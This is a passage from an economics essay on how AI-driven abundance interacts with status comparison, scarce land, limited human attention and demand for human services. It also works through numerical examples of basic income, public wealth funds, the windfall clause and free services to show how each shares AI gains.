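Imas and Graelin Mandel have since compared human-made art with art made by AI. People bid for physical prints, some described as the only copy and some as one of many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made prints and 21 per cent to that of AI-generated ones. Imas suggests that people regard anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, even when it is described as the only copy. The essay gives no sample size or margin of error for these percentages, so the exact gap may not be reliable.

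Imas uses the result to forecast where spending will go, but it also indicates how much value remains when everyone has a copy. If a human-made print is worth 100 to its owner when there are many, it is worth 144 as the only one. Making copies for everybody would remove the 44 that came from exclusivity, just under a third of the print's value to its owner. The owner would keep the rest, and everyone else would get something worth having.

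### Which gains are hard to cancel

Solnick and Hemenway followed up in 2005 with a broader set of questions. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes their finding that "health and safety issues were among the least positional". Comparison with others also mattered more to people for good things, such as eating out, than for bad things, such as unpleasant dental procedures.

Visibility explains part of this ranking, but not why intelligence and a supervisor's praise rank near the top, since outsiders cannot easily see either. A more likely reason is that people can hardly judge these things without a comparison, whereas a toothache hurts just as much whether or not other people have one. Nobody can tell how clever they are without meeting other people, and praise means little if a supervisor gives it to everyone.

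Whether a promise to benefit everyone can be kept therefore depends partly on what the benefits are. If θ is 0.6 for houses and 0.1 for health, people would keep 40 per cent of the benefit of a shared improvement in housing and 90 per cent of the benefit of one in health. They would also have less reason to compete with each other over health, because one person's cure does not make another person's treatment seem worse. It is therefore safer to promise that AI will rid everyone of malaria than that it will give everyone a larger house, even if robots can do both equally cheaply.

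The evidence is better for how goods rank than for the size of the gaps between them. Surveys find that people compare houses and cars more than insurance, and the spending studies also suggest that people compare visible goods more. But the Costa Rican students' answers gave a θ of 0.41 for insurance, and no study here has measured a θ for health as low as 0.1.

Providing goods publicly does not stop people from comparing themselves with others either. Solnick and Hemenway found that people were more likely to want to be ahead in public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than in private ones. If a government spends AI wealth on playgrounds instead of cheques, people may compare neighbourhoods rather than households.

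People also judge some kinds of health care by comparison with others, as they do houses. Attractiveness, which plastic surgery can improve, was among the things people most wanted to have more of than others. In Harvard Magazine, Solnick points out that people who have cosmetic surgery raise the standard for everyone else, and Hemenway doubts that people would be happier if surgery made everybody better-looking. They suggest that if health insurance covered it, people might have to pay for operations just to keep up with how others look. Repairing a burned face is different because most of the benefit is being able to eat, speak and go out without pain.

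Patients can compete for places in a queue for treatment without comparing themselves with others. Someone waiting for a new hip doesn't mind that the neighbour can walk, but if a surgeon can operate on only five people a day, it matters a great deal whether they are fifth or sixth in line. Like a degree, a place near the front is useful because it puts a person ahead of others. If everyone bought insurance that promised faster treatment, they would all pay more and wait as long as before. More surgeons, or machines that could operate safely, would shorten the wait for everyone. Shortening the wait for donor organs would also require a way to grow or replace them.

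Safety has a similar exception. In a collision, a heavy car protects the people inside it but makes the crash more dangerous for the people in the other car. Each family therefore has a reason to buy a heavier car than its neighbours have, even if it doesn't care what they think. Smoke alarms do not have this effect, and one family's alarm may also help save the house next door.

Free time is the most mixed case. Veblen described husbands who worked so that their wives could be seen to be idle, and a fortnight on a distant island can be as much of a display as a car, particularly for someone who posts photographs of it. Such islands are also in fixed supply, but weeks off work are not, and people can spend them at home without anyone noticing. This may be one reason why surveys disagree about holidays. Only 20 per cent of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents preferred having more holiday than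 others to having more holiday overall, whereas about half of the Costa Rican students did in a comparable choice.

Free time can be worth more when others have more of it too. Someone who is the only one of their friends with Fridays off can go for a walk, but needs friends with the same day free to play football. For hours spent with others, θ is below zero, and a shorter working week is better if everyone gets it.

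## Where spending goes when AI makes most goods cheap

When AI makes most goods cheap, people can use the money they save to bid for land. Suppose a household with an income of 100 spends 80 on manufactured goods and 20 on renting a plot of land, and the price of goods falls to a tenth of what it was. If the household then buys three times as many goods as before, it pays 24 for them and has 76 left for land. But every other household in town also has 76 left, and there is no more land than before. They bid against one another until an ordinary plot rents for 76, and everyone stays on the plot they had. The households are still better off, because they have three times the goods, but all the money they saved goes to the landowner.

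The same can happen with anything people want that nobody can produce more of. Besides land, the most likely candidates are other people's attention and work that customers want a human to do.

### Land

In the simplest case, every household spends a fixed share of its income on land. If all incomes double, each household bids twice as much, the price of land doubles and nobody's plot grows.

Scarce land reduces the benefit of shared growth, just as comparison does, even if θ is 0. A household whose well-being is 0.8 ln(goods) + 0.2 ln(land) always spends a fifth of its income on land. If its income alone rises tenfold, it can have ten times as much of both. If everyone's income rises tenfold, it gets ten times the goods but no more land, which is worth as much to it as a 6.3-fold rise in its income alone. Someone with a θ of 0.2 and no interest in land would gain the same amount from the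 shared growth.

More goods may not make up for a lack of space. Economists measure how readily people substitute other goods for land with the *elasticity of substitution*. This is the percentage by which people reduce the ratio of land to other goods they consume when the relative price of land rises by 1 per cent. It is 1 for households that spend a fixed share of their budget on land whatever its relative price. Below 1, land and goods are poor substitutes, and land takes a growing share of spending as goods become plentiful.

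Suppose nearly everyone in a town owns the plot they live on. Each owner has 80 units of goods a year and a plot that would rent for 20. A few tenants have incomes of 100 and pay 20 to rent the same kind of plot. Then the owners' supply of goods rises tenfold. In the table, a household's gain is the factor by which both its goods and its land would have had to grow to make it as well off as this change does, so a number below 1 is a loss.

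| After tenfold growth in goods | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent on an ordinary plot (20 before) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Gain of an owner | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Gain of a tenant whose income also rises tenfold | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Gain of a tenant whose income stays the same | 0.63 | 0.13 |

At an elasticity of 1, tenants whose incomes keep up do as well as owners. At 0.5, the ordinary plot rents for 2,000, twice a tenant's new income. The tenant moves to a plot about a third of the size and has 3.6 times as many goods as before, but is only slightly better off overall. At 0.4, even with ten times the income, the tenant would be worse off than before the growth.

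The history of house prices gives some idea of which case is more realistic. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017) collected house prices in 14 advanced economies from as early as 1870 to 2012. They found that real prices roughly tripled on average after 1900, with nearly all of the rise coming after the middle of the century. They attribute about 80 per cent of the increase between 1950 and 2012 to land, while construction costs hardly changed in the later decades. The 80 per cent estimate assumes that land makes up half of a home's value, but if it makes up only a quarter, land still accounts for more than 70 per cent of the increase.

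In the last decades of the twentieth century, house prices rose considerably faster than incomes. This would happen if people could not easily substitute other goods for land, but easier mortgages and stricter planning rules could also have caused it. From the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, the price of housing land stayed about the same, even though populations and incomes grew substantially. The economist David Ricardo had argued in 1817 that growth would benefit landowners disproportionately, but owners of building land did not gain disproportionately during that period.

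House price growth also differs greatly between countries. In Germany, prices rose by 0.4 per cent a year over the whole period, which adds up to about half in a century. In Australia they rose by about 2 per cent a year, enough to multiply a price by seven in a century. In Japan they fell over the last two decades of the data. A rich country can therefore avoid soaring land prices, and AI might help in several ways.

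Cheaper construction helps tenants only if it leads to more homes. Suppose a flat sells for 300,000, half for the building and half for the land. If robots cut construction costs by 90 per cent and the land price stayed the same, the flat would sell for 165,000. But if the city allows no more flats than before, buyers will still pay 300,000 and the landowner will keep the saving.

Denser building can provide more homes where land is scarce. Ten flats on the site of one house give ten households somewhere to live without any new land, and a tower on a lake shore could give a hundred households a view of the water, though not a quiet setting. The main obstacle is often getting permission to build. Nearby homeowners may vote against towers to protect their street or because scarcity keeps their own homes valuable, and AI does not obviously weaken either motive.

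New towns avoid this problem, since most countries have plenty of cheap, remote land. Robots could build houses there quickly, but people want to live near friends, hospitals and work, so a new town attracts residents only if many others move there too. Cheaper travel makes this easier. Before the Second World War, railways and trams brought a lot of land within reach of cities, which is probably partly why land stayed cheap. Driverless cars might have a similar effect.

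AI could also make where people live depend less on where they work. People who work from home, or who no longer work at all, have less reason to pay for a flat near an office. This should lower rents in business districts but might raise them near the sea, where many more people would be free to live.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the broader claim that physical limits are really gaps in knowledge, which enough computing power can fill. This is plausible for energy and floor space, much as farmers have learned to grow more food on less land. But the argument doesn't work for someone who wants to live next door to their parents, because only a few houses are next door.

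A tenant who will never own land can rely much more on a promise of a spacious home somewhere than on a promise of a home in the town where they grew up. Even that first promise would require cities to allow more building.

### Attention

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a blog post about his essay, quotes his best-known remark, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon illustrated the idea with a pair of rabbits his neighbours had given their daughter, observing that a world with plenty of rabbits is short of lettuce.

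AI makes text very cheap to produce, but readers have no more hours than before. This can strain sites such as arXiv, where researchers post papers that journals have not yet reviewed and volunteer moderators check each submission. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then two years to double again. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

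Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers a person could write, so moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. The site calls this a stopgap while it improves its moderation methods.

Submissions still rose despite the cap, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent. They had been growing by about 3 per cent a month, so the cap may have slowed them, though one month of data is too little to tell. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) had expected large teams to get round the cap by taking turns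 to submit, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors.

Much of the harm falls on people who have not submitted more papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks. If all researchers used AI to write twice as many papers, moderators would have half as long for each, and the average paper would have at most half as many readers as before. Researchers would be in the same kind of race as people who take longer degrees to compete for the same number of jobs, except that some of the extra papers may contain useful discoveries.

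Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the cap, how much science arXiv can publish now depends on human capacity and no longer on how much science is being done. She has a point about publication, since a researcher who makes ten real discoveries in a month can post only two of them under their own name, and rejected papers count towards the limit. But even if arXiv had accepted everything, human capacity would still determine how much of it anyone read.

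AI can do some of the reading. It could help moderators find copied or empty papers, and help a chemist find the three papers this week that matter to her. Human attention also matters less where people want only the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that AI agents will do much of people's shopping, so sellers will gain little from attracting human attention. A shopper who wants a reliable washing machine loses nothing if no human reads the advertisements. But an agent can't replace human readers for an author who wants people to spend an evening with their novel.

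Unknown writers may find it harder to get noticed as text becomes plentiful. In *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, Kirgis (2026) argues that people choosing from a large pile rely on style as a sign of substance, such as by treating bad grammar as a sign of poor research, and that AI makes such signs useless. They may turn to reputation instead. Since January 2026, for example, new authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an existing author, where an academic e-mail address used to be enough. This is a reasonable defence against spam, but it makes knowing an existing author more valuable.

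arXiv could have charged for places instead. A fee would favour rich universities, whereas under the cap a student and a Nobel laureate each get two submissions. An equal quota doesn't create any more attention, and it gives no one a right to be read. But it does guarantee newcomers with an endorsement a share of the moderators' time that richer people cannot buy from them.

### Work that people want a human to do

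People who own no land may still be able to earn money by selling their time. Imas, an economist at Chicago Booth, expects that as AI makes goods cheaper, people will spend more on what he calls the *relational sector*, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. He includes the work of teachers, nurses, therapists, waiters and childcare workers as well as artists.

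Imas begins with Starbucks, which spent years automating its shops to raise profits. Machines can make coffee easily, but the company decided the automation had been a mistake. It hired more baristas and brought back handwritten notes on cups, because customers stayed longer when the service was friendlier. One company's change of plan is weak evidence, but it illustrates his point.

He argues that when machines make goods more cheaply, people can afford more of everything, but they do not buy proportionally more of everything. In 1900, about 40 per cent of American workers were in farming, compared with less than 2 per cent today. Farms produce far more than they did, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services, and workers moved into those industries.

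AI would make most other goods cheap, as machines did with food. Imas expects people to spend the money they save on services provided by other people, because they buy more of these as they get richer. In 2022, the highest-earning fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the lowest-earning fifth, and the gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He adds that people want some things partly because others cannot have them, as in his experiments with T-shirts and prints, and that this desire is hard to satisfy.

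A business would ordinarily respond to this demand by automating, but if customers are paying partly for a human to serve them, automation removes some of what they pay for. Services provided by people therefore stay expensive while other things become cheap, and they take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. People usually complain about its effect on the price of schools and hospitals, but Imas regards it as a good way to keep people in work.

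He bases the claim that people spend differently as they get richer on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021). When farming becomes more productive, people may move their spending to services because they are richer (an income effect) or because food has become cheap relative to services (a price effect). The paper separates the two effects with a model fitted to data from 39 countries since the Second World War.

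Imas quotes Comin and colleagues' finding that income effects account for over 75 per cent of the change, a figure from their 2019 revision. In their 2020 manuscript, the figure is over 73 per cent of the shift in employment that their model predicts within countries. The published article's abstract attributes "the bulk" of the change to income effects. An earlier study by Timo Boppart, which used American data and a different model, found that income and price effects were about equally important.

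Even if the higher figure is right, it supports only part of Imas's argument. Comin and colleagues mostly divide the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services include banking and telephone calls as well as nursing, and most telephone customers would be happy to get their service without speaking to an employee. The data can show that richer people buy more services, but not that they want humans to provide them, because until recently there was usually no machine alternative.

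Imas claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, and he notes that the sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He does not claim that workers will keep their present share of total income, and he accepts that much of it may go to land and energy.

### Whether new products will absorb the money

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab (Forethought, *Philip Trammell*), thinks the share of income that people earn by working will probably fall towards zero. He argued this in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), which Imas discusses, and he replied to Imas in a comment under Imas's essay.

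He starts by showing how Imas could be right. Suppose a person's well-being is

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they have and L the amount of human service. N is a ceiling: existing kinds of machine-made goods can add no more than this to anyone's well-being, however many they own. The ceiling for human service is only 1, so this person doesn't care about it very much.

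Let N and K both be 10, and L be 1. Human service then takes about 9 per cent of spending. If machines produce ten times as much of the same goods, K rises to 100, and one more machine-made good adds almost no benefit. People would give up many of these goods for a little more human service, so its share of spending rises to about 99 per cent. A mild taste for human performers could therefore support an economy in which nearly everyone works as a performer.

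If machines also invent new products that raise the ceiling to 100, the share of spending on services performed by humans falls to about 1 per cent. Trammell considers this far more likely because it has happened before. As people became vastly richer, they spent the money on new products such as cars and smartphones, which more of the old goods could not replace. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unaware of these products, could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on songs.

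He thinks the same happens to particular products. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now. Its share fell because other firms saw how much money it made and invented alternatives, not because people stopped liking it. If human service became so expensive that it took most of people's income, firms would stand to make enormous profits by inventing something people liked nearly as much.

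Trammell therefore considers what the rich buy today a poor guide to future spending. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income may have spent a lot on musicians and servants. Predicting that an ordinary American, once as rich, would do the same would have been a mistake, because the American can buy products that didn't exist then. Trammell also cites work by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend more of their money on things that take a lot of labour to make, but that workers' share of income has still fallen as the country has grown richer. New uses for machines more than offset the effect of richer households' spending on labour-intensive products.

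Besides new products, spending may go instead to things that will stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets, or to contests such as lawsuits, advertising and war. In the United States, mining makes up 1.2 per cent of the economy, more than the arts, entertainment and recreation combined. Wages in those three fields come to less than 0.6 per cent of the economy.

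Human service also takes up the customer's time. Trammell observes that many people prefer driverless taxis, and that a rich person with this preference would not take a taxi with a driver even if it were free. If machines can provide an evening far more enjoyable than a play, people may skip the theatre however cheap the tickets are. They also have limited appetite for human-cooked food and limited room for human-made furniture.

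He does not expect competition for status to save workers either. Rich people can show off by hiring servants, but also by owning a football club or a rocket company, or just by having more money than anyone else. Those who compete by investing will own a growing share of everything, because they don't spend their money on servants.

Imas replies in his essay that the relational sector includes far more than singers and artists. He accepts that factories put most craftsmen out of business, but thinks this happened because most households were too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made shirt. Once shirts cost almost nothing, he argues, people can afford to care who made them.

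Trammell seems right that we can learn little about workers' future share of income from today's billionaires. We can also learn little from the nearly 50 million jobs in care, education and hospitality, because employers have had no machine that could do most of that work. Much depends on whether people want only the results of a nurse's work, as with a weaver's, or also want a human to do it, as with a singer's. Machines may become better at helping patients recover, but many patients also want somebody to sit with them, and nobody yet knows how much they would pay for that alone.

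People can also keep work for reasons other than customers liking a human touch. *What Will Remain for People to Do* lists moral limits, which apply where a task calls for human judgement of right and wrong, and comparative advantage. Under comparative advantage, even if machines are better than people at everything, it can be efficient to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind, but this does not guarantee them a good wage.

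### A status games economy

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, divides the future economy into three parts. In the "solvable" economy, machines can measure how well they are doing, and prices fall towards the cost of computing. In the "verified" economy, customers pay an expert to check the machine's work and take the blame if it fails, as a doctor or structural engineer might. In the "status games" economy, people pay for things because they are scarce, and sellers often make them scarce on purpose.

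Catalini and his colleagues expect proof that a human was involved to become a luxury. They think sellers will provide it with cryptographic records, much as a certificate shows that a diamond is real. Someone who bought a hand-knitted scarf would then be paying less for the clothing than for the hours that somebody gave up to knit it. On this view, people will keep doing some kinds of work because human time is scarce, even though machines are more efficient.

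This is a forecast, with no estimate of how large such an economy would be. If it happens, those who sell the service would benefit from other people's wish to show off. Households that hire waiters to impress one another end up no more impressive than before, just as when they all buy bigger cars, but the waiters earn a wage.

Paid service work might put people in a position that few would choose. The servants in livery whom Veblen described also had jobs, because their master wanted to display his wealth. Hours of service, like attention, have to come from people, so if some people are to have many servants, many others must have none. In a town where everyone is about equally rich, nurses and singers hire each other, but if a few families own the machines, most of the human service would probably go to them.

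Catalini and his colleagues also expect the highest pay in this economy to go to people who can offer something personal. Imas argues that a worker need not be Picasso, only someone whose involvement makes a product feel made for a particular person. He may be right, but workers who lose other jobs will compete to do the same, which holds down pay, and a shy accountant of 55 has no obvious advantage over the others.

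Trammell points out that wages can rise even while workers' share of income falls sharply. If an economy's output grows a hundredfold and workers' share falls from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, average pay still rises about eightfold. If everyone spends a fifth of their income on land, land becomes a hundred times as expensive. Someone on average pay can then afford only a twelfth of the land they had but about eight times the goods, which leaves them as well off as if they had about 3.3 times as much of everything. Most people could earn much less than the average if a few famous entertainers receive most of the pay.

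Someone with no land and no service that anyone will pay for must live on savings, family or public support. If a government pays them a benefit that buys the same quantity of manufactured goods as today, they end up worse off, because they face the same higher rents as everyone else. If land became a hundred times as expensive, they would be as badly off as if they had lost 60 per cent of everything they consume. They would gain only if the benefit bought more than two and a half times as many goods as it does now.

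## What benefit-sharing proposals do to goods that cannot be multiplied

The AI company Anthropic says the main economic challenge of advanced AI is sharing the gains widely rather than producing growth. Proposals for doing so include cash, shares in AI firms, free services, computing time and several taxes. Each affects who gets lakeshore, but none would create more of it. The proposals also differ in how much they raise the minimum that anyone has, and in whether they narrow the gaps between people.

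### Three households and a fixed stock of land

Suppose three households earn 20, 50 and 200, and each spends a fifth of its income on renting land from an owner who lives elsewhere. The amount of land is fixed, and each household's share of it equals its share of total income. The poorest household therefore has 7.4 per cent of the land (20 out of 270). AI then adds 90 to the households' total income.

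If the three households split the 90 equally, the poorest household's share of the land rises to 13.9 per cent. If the richest household owns the AI firms and keeps all 90, the poorest's share falls to 5.6 per cent. If each household gains in proportion to its income, each has a third more to spend and nobody's share changes. The table shows what happens when the richest household keeps some of the 90 and all three split the rest equally.

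| Amount split equally | Poorest's share of land | Middle's share | Richest's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 7.4% | 18.5% | 74.1% |
| 0 of 90 | 5.6% | 13.9% | 80.6% |
| 20 of 90 | 7.4% | 15.7% | 76.9% |
| 30 of 90 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 75.0% |
| 50 of 90 | 10.2% | 18.5% | 71.3% |
| 90 of 90 | 13.9% | 22.2% | 63.9% |

When the richest household keeps all the gains from AI, the poorest is worse off than before AI, even if it never compares itself with anyone. It still has 20 to spend, but land now costs a third more. That is as bad as losing nearly 6 per cent of everything it consumes.

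After an equal split, the households have 50, 80 and 230. Their order and the gaps between them, 30 and 150, are unchanged, but the richest now has 4.6 times as much as the poorest, down from ten times. The split would make a large difference to people who care about proportions but none to those who care about their rank or how many units they are behind.

In the equal split, the richest household gives up some land but gets more goods. If it doesn't compare itself with the others, the net gain is worth about as much to it as a 9 per cent rise in everything it consumes. If it does, the formula with θ applies. Its income has grown by 15 per cent and typical income by 66 per cent, so, leaving land aside, it gains only if its θ is below about 0.27.

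These shares make sense only for goods that can be divided. If the fixed stock were a single lakeside house, the richest household could outbid the others in every row of the table.

### Basic income

If a government took the whole 90 from the owners of the AI firms in tax and paid each household a universal basic income of 30, it would produce the equal split. This is the best case for the policy. The poorest household's income would more than double, its land would nearly double, and nobody would have to prove they are poor.

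Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey most of the proposals for sharing AI's gains. They argue that a basic income is by itself "neutral for inequality", because an equal payment does not change the variance of incomes (the average squared distance from the mean). In the example, the variance is 6,200 both before and after everyone receives 30. But their own formula divides each income by the average income, and on that measure the variance falls by 44 per cent. Their conclusion therefore holds for absolute gaps between incomes but not for shares of total income, which determine who gets the land.

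The effect of benefit-sharing depends on who pays for it. A government that charged every household 30 to pay every household 30 would achieve nothing.

They also warn that a fixed payment becomes irrelevant as the economy grows. Suppose the three households' earnings and the gain from AI all grow tenfold, but the basic income stays at 30 and the richest household keeps the rest of the gain. The poorest household then has 230 of a total income of 3,600, so it gets 6.4 per cent of the land, less than it had before AI. If the payment rises to 300, the household keeps its 13.9 per cent. Raising the payment in line with total income therefore protects people's access to land, but raising it only in line with the price of goods does not.

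In the example, landlords take a fifth of the basic income, so the obvious objection that they will take all of it doesn't hold there. Total rent rises from 54 to 72 however the households divide the 90, and the poorest household spends 6 of its extra 30 on land and 24 on goods. But this result assumes that all three households compete for the same land. If the poorest can only live in a district of equally poor people who all receive the same payment, their rents go up and none of them gets more space.

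Redistributing money from rich to poor does not necessarily make land cheaper either. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a transfer lowers the price of land only if the recipient would spend less of the money on land than the payer would have. Poor households often spend a larger share of their income on housing than rich ones do. Where that is the case, redistribution would raise rents, although the poor would still end up with more of the land.

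### Whether people will take money instead of status

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked the 7,106 who had jobs what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. The amounts rose in steps from 60 to 120 per cent of their current salary. About three-quarters would quit for 100 per cent or less, but a fifth refused even 120 per cent.

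Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most about work. About 17 per cent of those he could classify put social status or recognition first. These workers settled for the smallest offers, although one might expect them to be the hardest to buy out. Among people who accepted any offer, the median accepted was 60 per cent of salary for status-driven workers, 70 per cent for those who worked mainly for the money and 80 per cent for those who valued the work itself.

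One possible reason is that status-driven workers did not plan to stop competing. About 55 per cent said they would use the guaranteed income to look for other paid work or start a business, whereas most people who worked for the money chose leisure. But this can explain only part of the result, because after Jacobs adjusted for age, income, occupation and other differences, 49 per cent of status-driven workers planned to continue with paid work or a business, compared with 47 per cent of those who valued the work itself. Status-driven workers were also more confident of finding another job.

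These answers concern a hypothetical offer to one person whose colleagues keep their jobs. If AI replaced a whole profession, its former members who wanted recognition would all seek it elsewhere at the same time, and they could not all outrank one another.

The survey also offered people a percentage of their own salary, so a surgeon would get far more than a cleaner, whereas a basic income would pay them the same. In the example, 30 is 150 per cent of the poorest household's earnings but only 15 per cent of the richest's. Many workers who would give up their job for 80 per cent of their salary might therefore reject an equal payment, because it would leave them poorer and no better paid than anyone else.

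### Compensating people who lose work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, estimates how much money it would take to compensate workers. It sets out three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, without saying how likely each one is. In the extreme scenario, yearly output (GDP) is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, so their total income hardly changes, while income from capital is 81 per cent higher.

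People in management, professional, sales and office jobs earn 31 per cent less as a group than they would have without AI, because wages are lower and many have lost their jobs. Other workers gain nearly as much as this group loses. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore the first group's income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 per cent ahead.

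Restoring the office workers' income would not restore their access to land. If everyone spends a fifth of their income on land, its price rises by 32 per cent along with GDP, and an office worker who rents can afford about a quarter less land. To be as well off as without AI, the office workers would need an income nearly 6 per cent higher than the restored one. By a rough calculation, this would raise the cost of the transfer from 9 to almost 11 per cent of GDP. Someone with a θ of 0.5 whose reference group had become 20 per cent richer would need nearly 10 per cent more income to make up for the comparison alone.

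Money would not restore the old ranking of jobs either. In the extreme scenario, wages are 11.5 per cent lower in office work and 34 per cent higher elsewhere, so an accountant who would have earned 50 per cent more than an electrician now earns slightly less. The government can top up the accountant's income, but that may not bring the same respect as a salary.

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that compensation is easier than the scenarios suggest. He says that over ten years much of the adjustment happens without anyone changing careers, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. A government could also tax workers' pay less and consumption more. If workers receive 45 per cent of income and do 45 per cent of the consuming, each dollar of tax that moves from their pay to consumption saves them 55 cents. He adds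 that governments have found large sums before, as in 2020, when American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP.

The Marginal Revolution post *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) considers a case in which the economy grows by 10 per cent a year for ten years and workers' share of income falls from 60 to 22.9 per cent. A transfer of only 5.3 per cent of GDP would then give workers as a whole the income they would have had without AI.

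His arithmetic is correct, and it matters a great deal for what people can buy in shops. But even with the transfer, workers' share of national income would fall from 60 per cent to about 28 per cent. If everyone spent the same fraction of their income on land, workers' share of the land would also fall by more than half. Tenants who spent a fifth of their income on land would need 16 per cent more income to compensate, which would raise the transfer to about 10 per cent of GDP. That is still affordable in an economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been, and workers who own their homes would not need the extra income. Compensation is harder to afford if AI displaces many workers without making the economy much larger. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which compensating office workers would take 84 per cent of the gain in GDP.

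### Public wealth funds, shares and the windfall clause

A government that owns part of AI firms can pay people from the profits. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would pass the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens, according to The Decoder. OpenAI calls its ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory". Growiec and colleagues discuss a similar idea, universal basic capital, which gives each person a right to part of the income from capital.

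In the example, a fund that owned a third of the AI firms would receive 30 of the 90 and pay each household 10. The poorest household would have 8.3 per cent of the land, slightly more than before AI. But the middle household's share would fall from 18.5 to 16.7 per cent, because the 10 it received would not make up for the 60 that the richest kept. The fund would have to pay out 50 in total for neither household to lose land. A public fund can therefore help the poor while leaving people in the middle with less land than before.

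A fund's main attraction is that its payments grow with profits, without a new vote each year. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their right to the income or buy other people's, or ownership would become concentrated again. Pooling the shares could also earn higher returns than giving everybody a few of their own. Philip Trammell reports Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns, and that bigger endowments did better. Unlike a family with a few shares, a national fund could invest on that scale.

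It is less certain whether there will be enough profit to share. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) asks how productive AI must become to pay for a transfer worth 11 per cent of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each American adult. If the United States kept taxing company profits at today's rate, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as current automation at the tasks it can take over. If the public received a third of AI profits, through taxes or ownership, the required multiple would fall to 3.2. By the same formula, taking all of the profits would lower it only to about 1.6, so raising the public's share to a third achieves most of the possible reduction.

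These figures depend on uncertain assumptions, including that machines can do 42 per cent of tasks and that running costs take 60 per cent of the income from AI. In the example, transferring 11 per cent of total income would give the poorest household 9.2 per cent of the land and the middle household 17.6 per cent, which is still a little less than the middle household had before AI.

Nayebi also finds that a monopoly makes the transfer easier to fund because its profits are larger, though customers supply those profits by paying higher prices. A government that relied on dividends from AI firms might become reluctant to break up a monopoly. Even if everyone received equal dividends, the people who controlled the firms would keep their influence.

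Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its profits if those profits become extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Companies may be more willing to sign while such profits seem unlikely, and the money can go to people in any country, including those whose governments could never tax the firm.

Suppose the richest household has promised to share half of any AI gain above 50. If it gains 90, it gives up 20. Splitting this 20 equally is just enough to keep the poorest household's share of land at 7.4 per cent, while giving it all to the poorest household would raise that share to 11.1 per cent. But if three firms with different owners had earned 30 each, none would have reached 50, so nobody would have owed anything. The clause works only if one company earns far more than the others and someone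 can enforce the promise.

### Free services and guaranteed computing power

A government could use the 90 to give each household free services worth 30 instead of cash. If these services replace things households already buy, such as bus tickets, households can spend the savings on land. The poorest household then ends up with the same 13.9 per cent as under a basic income, and the landlord collects the same extra rent.

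The result is different if the services are new. Suppose AI makes it possible to cure a previously incurable disease, and the government treats everyone for free. No household was paying for a cure before, so they still have 20, 50 and 200 to spend, and rents and shares of land do not change. The poorest household gets the full value of the cure, with none of it going to the landlord. People also seem to compare their health with others' less than they compare their houses, so providing new treatments for free may be the safest way to spend AI wealth on everyone.

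Cash lets people choose what they need. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* argues that people are at least as well off by their own standards with cash as with services that cost the same. But providing care directly is the cheapest way to ensure that everyone gets a certain minimum of it.

A government can also share a fixed-supply good directly, by opening a beach to the public or handing out places by lot. The same paper considers giving everyone points that they can spend only on that good. With equal points, each of the three households would get a third of the land, whatever its income. But a household that would rather have money could not sell its points to one that wanted a garden. In the model, equal points maximize total well-being only if everyone cares equally about land.

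A guarantee of computing power is harder to classify. In its April paper, OpenAI treats access to AI as essential for taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity, and Altman wants to give everyone a lot of computing power. One way would be a monthly allowance of computing time, which people could use or perhaps sell.

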